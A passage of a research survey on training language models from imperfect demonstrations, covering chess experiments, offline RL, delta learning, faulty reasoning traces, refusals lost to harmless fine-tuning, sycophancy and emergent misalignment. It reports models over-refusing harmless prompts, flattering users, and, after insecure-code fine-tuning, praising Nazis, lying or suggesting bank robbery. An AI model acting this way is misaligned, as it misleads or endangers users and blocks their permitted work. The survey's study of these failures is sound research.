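The right answer can be the most common one without a majority of demonstrators giving it. If 30% gave it and the rest were spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer would have only 10%. In the example of nine identical bad answers and one good one, the most common answer is bad because the errors agree, not simply because there are so many of them.

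Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, developed this idea into a theory. With $k$ experts who answer the same questions equally often, a perfectly fitted model reproduces the average $\bar f$ of their answer distributions $f_i$. Its average reward $R$ is then the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Ordinary sampling therefore can't beat the best expert, but sampling at a lower temperature can, because it turns the average into something close to a majority vote. The team proves that some low temperature beats the best expert if and only if greedy decoding does.

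The experts' strengths can also complement each other. For example, if five experts each know one of five subjects and guess among four options in the other four, each is right 40% of the time overall. In every subject, the pooled answers give the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, so a model that always picks the most likely option gets everything right.

These results assume unlimited data and experts who all answer the same questions. Chat datasets rarely contain several answers to one prompt, so any voting would have to happen across similar prompts. Voting of that kind depends on how the model generalises, as does OpenChat's claimed gain over training on GPT-4's conversations alone. Long answers are also harder, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most common whole answer.

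### The chess experiments

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained separate 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. The training text contained only the moves and the result, so the models had to learn the rules from the games. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

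At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500. The first of these models was rated more than 400 points above the best player in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the best players in its data.

Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 came from a small number of positions. On average, the change raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions it raised it by more than five. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder, each in a different way. Some of the gain may also come from removing the model's own errors, since a model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

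The team attributes the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players in the 1,500 dataset varied their moves less than those in the weaker datasets, so there may have been fewer scattered errors to cancel out. That is plausible, but all three models may instead have reached the limit of what a small network can do without seeing the board. Training a larger model on the same games would help decide between these explanations.

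Chess is also an unusually favourable case, with a fixed set of legal moves and a clear winner. The team tried lower temperatures on a reading-comprehension test with several language models and found that scores improved, but this didn't test whether the models had outperformed the people who wrote their data. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the method removes errors, and they present no evidence that it produces solutions an expert couldn't have found.

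### What rewards add

If 60% of demonstrators share a mistake, majority voting will repeat it. But if the data record which answers succeeded, a learner can use that reward to choose the right answer even though it is in the minority. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when it beats plain imitation.

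Their analysis uses a number, $C^*$, to measure how well the data cover good behaviour. $C^*$ is how often the best policy takes an action in a situation divided by how often that action appears in the data, using the largest value over all situations. It is 1 if the best policy produced the data. In the example where only 40% of answers are right, it is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If a necessary action never appears in the data, $C^*$ is infinite and the guarantees fail.

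For a task with effective length $H$, $|S|$ possible situations and $N$ recorded steps, the two methods fall short of the best policy by at most the following amounts, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$\text{imitation: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

More data shrinks every term except imitation's first, which stays above zero unless the demonstrators were perfect. The reinforcement learner avoids this term by estimating the value of each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. It also subtracts a penalty from the estimates for actions that are rare in the data, so that it doesn't choose an action because of one lucky success.

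With perfect demonstrations and no further assumptions, neither imitation nor reinforcement learning has an advantage. Reinforcement learning does better when a task is long and has only a few critical moments. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but has to grip it correctly. Imitation copies all of the demonstrator's movements equally, while reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn which ones matter.

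The team tested this on simulated robot tasks, with equal amounts of data from a scripted expert or from a noisy version of it that sometimes failed. The scores are success rates:

| Task | Imitation, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

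Most of the improvement came from switching to the noisy data, whose failures showed the learner what to avoid and how to recover. Without careful tuning, the method did about as well as imitation on expert data, or worse. Imitation also did better on some other tasks, such as opening a door with a robot hand.

The analysis assumes that the rewards are right on average and that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, as in tasks that end in success or failure. Random errors in the rewards average out with more data, but a systematic error, such as a judge's preference for long answers, would teach the learner the wrong behaviour. Maths problems and programs with tests fit these assumptions fairly well, but ordinary chat logs don't, because nobody recorded whether each answer was good. In place of such records, OpenChat gave the same reward to every answer from a given source.

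### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A model can sometimes learn from comparisons between answers instead of from a reward. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even though imitating the better of the two would make the model worse.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

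$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model. SFT makes the chosen answer more likely in absolute terms, while DPO only requires it to become more likely relative to the rejected one.

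In a pilot study, the team took an existing preference dataset and removed every answer from models near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it to 64.5.

A toy experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B normally used 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned to use more headings, and it used far more than any answer in its data. A model can surpass its demonstrators in this way, but the pairs didn't indicate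 how many headings would be too many.

For the main experiment, the team replaced the preference data for Tülu 3 8B. The original recipe used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of scoring by GPT-4o. The new one took all the chosen answers from one small model and all the rejected answers from a smaller relative, with no judge. Averages cover 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after DPO | GSM8K score of that model | Tülu's GSM8K score after DPO |
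|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

The best small pair, which used Qwen 2.5 3B, matched the original recipe at a fraction of the cost. But Qwen 2.5 3B was slightly stronger than Tülu on average and scored twice as high on MATH (63.1 against 31.2), so the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen is a better test of learning from weaker models. It was far behind Tülu overall and nearly ten points behind on GSM8K, yet pairs built on its answers raised Tülu's GSM8K score by 3.8 points.

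The team then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. SFT on a model's answers helped only if that model was stronger than Tülu, while DPO helped even with answers from weaker models. DPO with answers from the 3-billion-parameter model helped Tülu more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion one, although Tülu had already been through SFT on strong data and may have had little to gain from more. Gains from DPO increased with the quality gap in each pair until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse, possibly because training made rejected answers less likely even though they were better than Tülu's own.

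### Why the difference can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it, on average, along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the preferred teacher's direction minus the other's.

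Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the truth. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their directions at right angles to it, which represent their errors. With all directions scaled to length 1, the student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle$$

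The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad. The right side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. This rarely happens, because unrelated errors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the team calculates that at least 90% of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

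The theory explains the direction of the improvement better than its size. If the errors in this example are completely unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Further training would eventually lower it to about 57%, because the student would end up pointing along the difference between its teachers. Real language models gained much more, perhaps because the pairs brought out abilities they already had.

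The larger model in a pair is also not always the better one to learn from. Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training with the best Qwen pair. Geng and colleagues think this is because the pair's 3-billion-parameter model was easier to jailbreak than its 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Delta learning since 2025

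The Olmo 3 team adopted the method but did not use weak chosen answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the original pairs ranked answers from Qwen3 32B, which had done harm as SFT data, above those from Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* reports that after preference training, the 7-billion-parameter Think model rose from 69.6 to 74.6 on AIME 2024 and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding test, while its IFEval score fell by two points.

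The method also seems to work for reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs of answers from two small reasoning models improved performance about as much as pairs of DeepSeek-R1 answers that a program had sorted into right and wrong.

The strongest challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a judge, and regenerated the answers using one larger and one smaller model. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.14 points when trained on the regenerated data, averaged over several choices of model pair.

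They blame habits of style that give away which model wrote an answer. If the larger model shows some feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller one with probability $p_r$, the feature alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a student that learns to favour bullet points will be right 75% of the time. More data from the same pair won't correct this, since the student learns the same shortcut from every example. Using more generators, even without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most models, which supports this explanation. The toy experiment with headings is an extreme case of the same problem.

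Curci and colleagues trained different and often smaller models than Geng and colleagues, on different prompts, so their results limit the hypothesis but don't overturn it. Model size may also be a poor guide to which answer in a particular pair is better. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), both answers were wrong in most pairs, so checking them couldn't show which was better. One pairing of 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter search models lowered Qwen3 8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

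### Training on faulty reasoning

Some recent experiments use no better answer and train on reasoning that went wrong, as nearly half of s1's solutions had. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out chains of reasoning) with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. Training on the full set produced higher scores, with 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% against 33.3% on another competition.

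The full set was more than twice as large as the filtered set, and the AIME gap was only two problems. The filter also removed many long attempts at hard problems, so the remaining correct traces were easier and more uniform. The comparison shows that filtering by final answer can discard useful material, but it doesn't show that wrong answers are as good as right ones.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that SFT on a stronger model's traces with wrong final answers can beat SFT on human-written solutions. It suggests this is because a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself, even when some steps are flawed. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many sound steps.

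Results from a reading task were less favourable. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did best when trained only on traces that led to correct answers. Training on all the traces came second, ahead of both no training and training only on incorrect traces. Set size probably mattered less here, since gains levelled off after 40% of the examples. A wrong answer about a short passage may also come from a basic misreading, which leaves fewer sound reasoning steps to learn from.

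Other researchers corrupt the steps and keep the right answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) used questions that break down into smaller steps a program can check. In its main test, models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers gave the most accurate final answers, ahead of those trained on correct steps. But their own intermediate steps were less accurate, and very poor on one dataset. The suggested reason is that the models learned the structure, which was the same in correct and incorrect traces, and ignored the content. *Position* (2025) cites similar work in which a model improved after training on traces whose mathematical operations were largely wrong.

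A model trained on corrupted demonstrations therefore mostly learns the form of a solution, which is to split a problem into parts, work at length and finish with an answer. Its final answers can also improve, provided that the answers in the data are right. But its steps lose their accuracy, which matters to anyone who reads them to check the model's work or learn from it.

Later training may undo some of the damage. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning can remove faulty reasoning picked up in SFT. In the paper's analysis of 601 traces with wrong final answers from an initial run, six types of error accounted for 93.51% of the traces, and early mistakes usually carried through to the end. A reward for the correct final answer would therefore discourage many faulty steps, but not those that still lead to the right answer.

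## Safety, honesty and refusals after training on ordinary mixed data

A model that outperforms its demonstrators at mathematics may still be worse than they were at refusing dangerous requests. This can happen even when nobody made the training data bad on purpose, as with shared chats, crowd-written answers and school maths problems.

It is unknown how training on mixed data affected OpenChat's safety, because Wang and colleagues reported no safety tests and used "align" to mean making models more helpful. They could have compared safety across three of their models, trained with C-RLFT on the full dataset, ordinary SFT on the same dataset, and SFT on the GPT-4 conversations alone. The GPT-4-only model averaged 64.5 on the chat benchmarks, between the other two. Testing all three on a few hundred harmful requests would have shown whether the labelled, mixed and curated data also differed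 in their effect on safety.

The paper claims, without testing it, that better instruction following can make responses safer. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) argues the opposite, because a model that follows instructions well will also follow malicious ones. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on Alpaca data and checked its first 50 answers to malicious instructions, of which 44 were unsafe. Models trained on ShareGPT start out safer because they inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. OpenChat presumably inherited some too, but its benchmarks don't show how many, or whether the GPT-4 tag makes refusals more likely.

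### Refusals lost to harmless data

Many developers start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for their own task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the refusals survive. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers for harm from 1 to 5. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for one pass over Alpaca, its answers received the worst grade on 31.8% of the instructions, compared with 1.8% for the original model. The comparison is only rough because the original model was tested with a different system prompt. Fine-tuning on Dolly also weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and Llama 2 7B Chat became less safe after similar training. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning either erased some of the models' earlier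 safety training or taught them to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They used 14,624 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions removed, and trained with five random seeds. Compliance with 440 unsafe requests rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise depended heavily on the seed. After four passes over Dolly, Llama's compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, so a researcher who trains only once per dataset could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the data.

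The team also had the small Llama answer the same prompts, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This harmed safety much less than training on the original answers, and one pass over the self-written Dolly answers even made the model safer. The loss of refusals seems to come mainly from content in the demonstrations that is new to the model, rather than from fine-tuning itself. A 1-billion-parameter model's answers are probably worse than Dolly's human-written ones, so the lower-quality data may have been safer in this case.

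A year later, an overlapping team reported milder results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths, science and reading questions with checkable answers. On 1,840 unsafe prompts, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and then less common. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Only Llama 3.2 1B was less safe on average, as it had been in the earlier study.

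The two studies don't conflict directly, because the later one used larger models and narrower data, and counted harmful answers instead of compliance. Some of its scores are also unreliable because the Qwen models, after training on multiple-choice questions, often replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the judge model marked many of these replies as unsafe.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K substantially weakened its safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also included this model and dataset in their runs. The length of training may explain the difference, since a run that stopped after one or two passes through the data would miss any later recovery.

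The topic of the training data may matter less than whether the answers contradict the model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), harmless examples weakened safety when they answered requests the model had tended to refuse, unless it could learn the change as a narrow surface pattern. This could explain why training a model on its own answers is fairly safe, since those answers rarely contradict its existing behaviour.

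### How many safety examples are enough?

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models on each mixture. They took hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of which were refusals. The models' responses became less harmful with 100 safety examples and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the data). The safety examples didn't make the models less helpful. LLaMA 7B's win rate on a subset of AlpacaEval was 30.2% without safety data, 34.2% with 500 safety examples and 33.0% with 2,000, and these differences are within the margin of error.

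The safety data also made the model too cautious on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill weeds. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the data, the model wrongly refused or was similarly overcautious on more than half of 50 such prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the wording of the safety data. Harmful requests contain many harmless words, and a model can learn to refuse in response to these words too. The paper reports that safety training that takes these cues into account gives a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suspect that their data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

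Refusals learned from a small set of safety examples can also be inconsistent. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased those examples as questions instead of instructions, the trained model complied more often with harmful instructions. The model trained without safety data usually rejected a prejudiced claim when they asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the claim when instructed to. A test that only asks for opinions would make such a model look much safer than it is.

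Restoring lost refusals seems harder than teaching them to a model that has none. Qi and colleagues mixed Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into Alpaca before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of answers with the worst harm grade fell from 31.8% without them to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The differences between the last three figures are about what chance would produce with 330 prompts, so using more than 250 examples did not clearly help. The model remained less safe than before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues think this is because its original safety came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a few refusals in SFT may not replace.

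Large open mixtures such as Tülu 3's now include data meant to improve safety. Finding out how many safety examples a large mixture needs would require training on several versions with different amounts, so a single safety score, such as Olmo 3.1's after SFT, isn't enough. Released models also vary widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The model's developer hasn't disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the data had too few refusals or a later stage of training removed the refusal behavior.

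Refusals written by another model can also include that model's description of itself. In Bianchi and colleagues' samples, GPT-3.5 Turbo describes itself as an AI language model "programmed to avoid using insulting language". That description is roughly true of LLaMA too, but an answer that named OpenAI as LLaMA's maker would be false. The Tülu 3 and K2-V2 teams reported references to other models in training data, which doesn't show how often a finished model misidentifies itself.

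### Flattery

A model flatters when it agrees with users or reassures them at the expense of accuracy or useful advice. Researchers call this sycophancy and usually blame preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked how much was already present after SFT. They tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three benchmarks:

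- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.
- The Perez tests measure how often it agrees with an opinion that fits the user's self-description. A score of 50% would show no tendency either way.
- ELEPHANT measures how often its advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Benchmark and model | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
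|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
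| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points. The ELEPHANT results are the strongest evidence against SFT data, because scores rose 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of SFT and then changed little.

However, the 92% figure understates the effect of the later stages because it includes flattery already present in the base model. Olmo 3's Perez score rose by 21.9 points, of which 8.0 came from SFT and 11.7 from the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewards checkable results. Preference training could also be an indirect cause, because frontier models wrote much of the SFT data after their own preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

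### Searching the data for flattery

To look for the responsible examples, the team used a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, sometimes called a persona vector. They took 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks a question with two possible answers. For each prompt $p_i$, they recorded the model's activations $a$ with the answer that agrees with the user, $c_i^+$, and with the one that doesn't, $c_i^-$. The average difference gives the direction $v$, and a training example $x$ gets a score $s(x)$:

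$$v = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\left[a(p_i,c_i^+) - a(p_i,c_i^-)\right], \qquad s(x) = \left(\bar a(x)-\mu\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\bar a(x)$ is the average activation over the example's answer, and $\mu$ is the average over all sampled training data. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than average.

The team then tested whether the direction affected behaviour by adding it to each model's activations while the model answered 20 new prompts. A judge's flattery score, out of 100, rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for Olmo 3. Subtracting the direction lowered Olmo 3's score to 16.2, so it seems to affect flattery in all three models, though less reliably in Olmo 3.

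In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the families, but SFT included 7 to 43 times as many examples. The highest-scoring datasets often featured named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad", which suggests that the score partly measures a cheerful tone. Filtering data by this score might therefore discard friendly but honest answers.

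The score also predicted the effect of preference training poorly. In all three model families, chosen answers scored higher on average than rejected ones, which should have pushed the models towards flattery, but five of the nine benchmark scores stayed the same or fell. Yang and colleagues didn't remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain the model, which would be the most direct test of such a screen, and they describe the scores as suggestive rather than causal. For now, the method seems more useful for choosing examples for people to inspect than for deleting data automatically.

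Training on examples written to discourage sycophancy doesn't necessarily remove it. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models accept false premises in mathematical problems. It also reports fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on examples from a curated set of 13,000, with 90% of the training data aimed at reducing sycophancy. The model's sycophancy rate fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. It became better at noticing false premises but often failed to work out how the problem should have been stated.

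### New facts and invented answers

Training on true answers can make a model less truthful if they contain facts it doesn't already know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions based on Wikidata. They first sorted the facts by how well the model knew them. They asked each question with ten prompts containing different worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. A fact was "highly known" if every greedy answer was right, "maybe known" if only some were, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right.

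They then fine-tuned the model on each category and on a natural mixture of all four, in which 36% of facts were unknown. The table shows accuracy on new questions, either at the best stopping point or after 50 passes, when the model had fully learned its training data.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, stopped early (%) | All questions, 50 passes (%) | Highly known facts, stopped early (%) | Highly known facts, 50 passes (%) |
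|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After fully learning the unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of questions about the facts it had known best. The test measured accuracy and did not directly measure how often the model made up facts, but each wrong answer was a false statement about something the model had previously got right.

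The damage came from learning the unfamiliar facts, not merely from having them in the dataset. Gekhman and colleagues estimated the relationship as

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, out of $|D|$ in total. If half the data are unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the other half as well lowers it to 36.4%. Models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly, so stopping early avoids most of the damage. At the best stopping point, which came after 5 to 10 passes, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference.

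A later experiment suggests that the damage can start sooner. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on facts the model already knew, but that were left out of training, peaked at 93% within the first two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts, which is good evidence that the new facts caused the decline. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged knowledge of people the model had already learned about, and that repeating the old facts helped only partly.

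False confidence may have a related cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those examples all had confident answers, the model would learn to answer confidently whether or not it knew the fact. Demonstrations from a much stronger model are particularly risky because they are more likely to contain facts the student doesn't know. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with news events showed that fine-tuning can add facts, but these results suggest that the model may lose older ones in the process.

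### Curated and mixed data compared

Gekhman and colleagues found that training only on the facts the model knew best gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.5% for the natural mixture. The less certain facts seem to have taught the model to use knowledge it could only sometimes recall. However, removing unknown facts did help in long training runs.

There is less evidence on refusals. None of the studies by Qi, Bianchi, Fraser and Vishnubhotla and their respective colleagues compared a mixed chat dataset with a subset chosen for quality. LIMA responded safely to 80% of its sensitive prompts, while Bianchi and colleagues' model trained only on Alpaca gave safe answers to 6 of 50 malicious instructions. But LIMA was about nine times as large as that model, was tested on different and often less hostile prompts, and had a few refusals in its training data. Those refusals may explain more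 of the difference than the quality of the other examples.

Selecting data for helpfulness could make a model less safe if the judge used to score the data filters out refusals. In Bianchi and colleagues' tests, a reward model trained to predict human ratings of general answer quality usually scored the safety-tuned models' answers to harmful prompts higher. It might therefore keep good refusals in a mixed dataset, but a judge that rated every refusal as unhelpful would remove them. A developer can easily check for this by counting the refusals before and after filtering.

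## Wrong answers in the training data and broad misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks it for something harmful. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly without such a request. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests whose answers all contained a security flaw and did not mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because nothing in the training data resembled the bad behaviour.

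The researchers also trained two comparison models. The first learned from secure answers to the same requests. The second learned from the same insecure answers, but in its training data, users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second model trained on the same insecure code, that code can't have been the whole cause of the misalignment.

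The size of the effect depends on the questions. The best-known figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When they repeated the experiment, 7.5% of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The insecure model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 99.0% for the secure one, so a developer who measured only refusals would have missed the problem.

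### How much bad data it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested other fields and other proportions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any field made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank.

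Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The grading may explain part of this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. But subtle errors were at least as harmful, and a judge model or a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss them.

The team then kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75% for insecure code. These figures are approximate because the team tried only a handful of mixtures. The team also warns that they are not lower limits, since deliberate data poisoning has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

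Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, looked for such thresholds for GPT-4o in coding, finance, health and law, using mixtures with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct answers. The paper describes its results inconsistently. According to the results section, 10–25% wrong data has "insignificant effects" on both performance and moral alignment. According to the conclusion, performance and safety drop dramatically when just 10% of the data is wrong. The abstract describes a dramatic loss of performance but not of moral alignment.

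The confusion probably comes from the point of comparison. In the paper's graphs, the "100% correct" point is GPT-4o with no fine-tuning at all, which answered 96–100% of the test questions correctly. Nearly all the fine-tuned models did worse, but the team never trained one on entirely correct answers, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some or all of the drop at 10% wrong data. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data and so has an interest in the conclusion that data need careful curation. (The paper's other advice, to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning, would do the company less good.)

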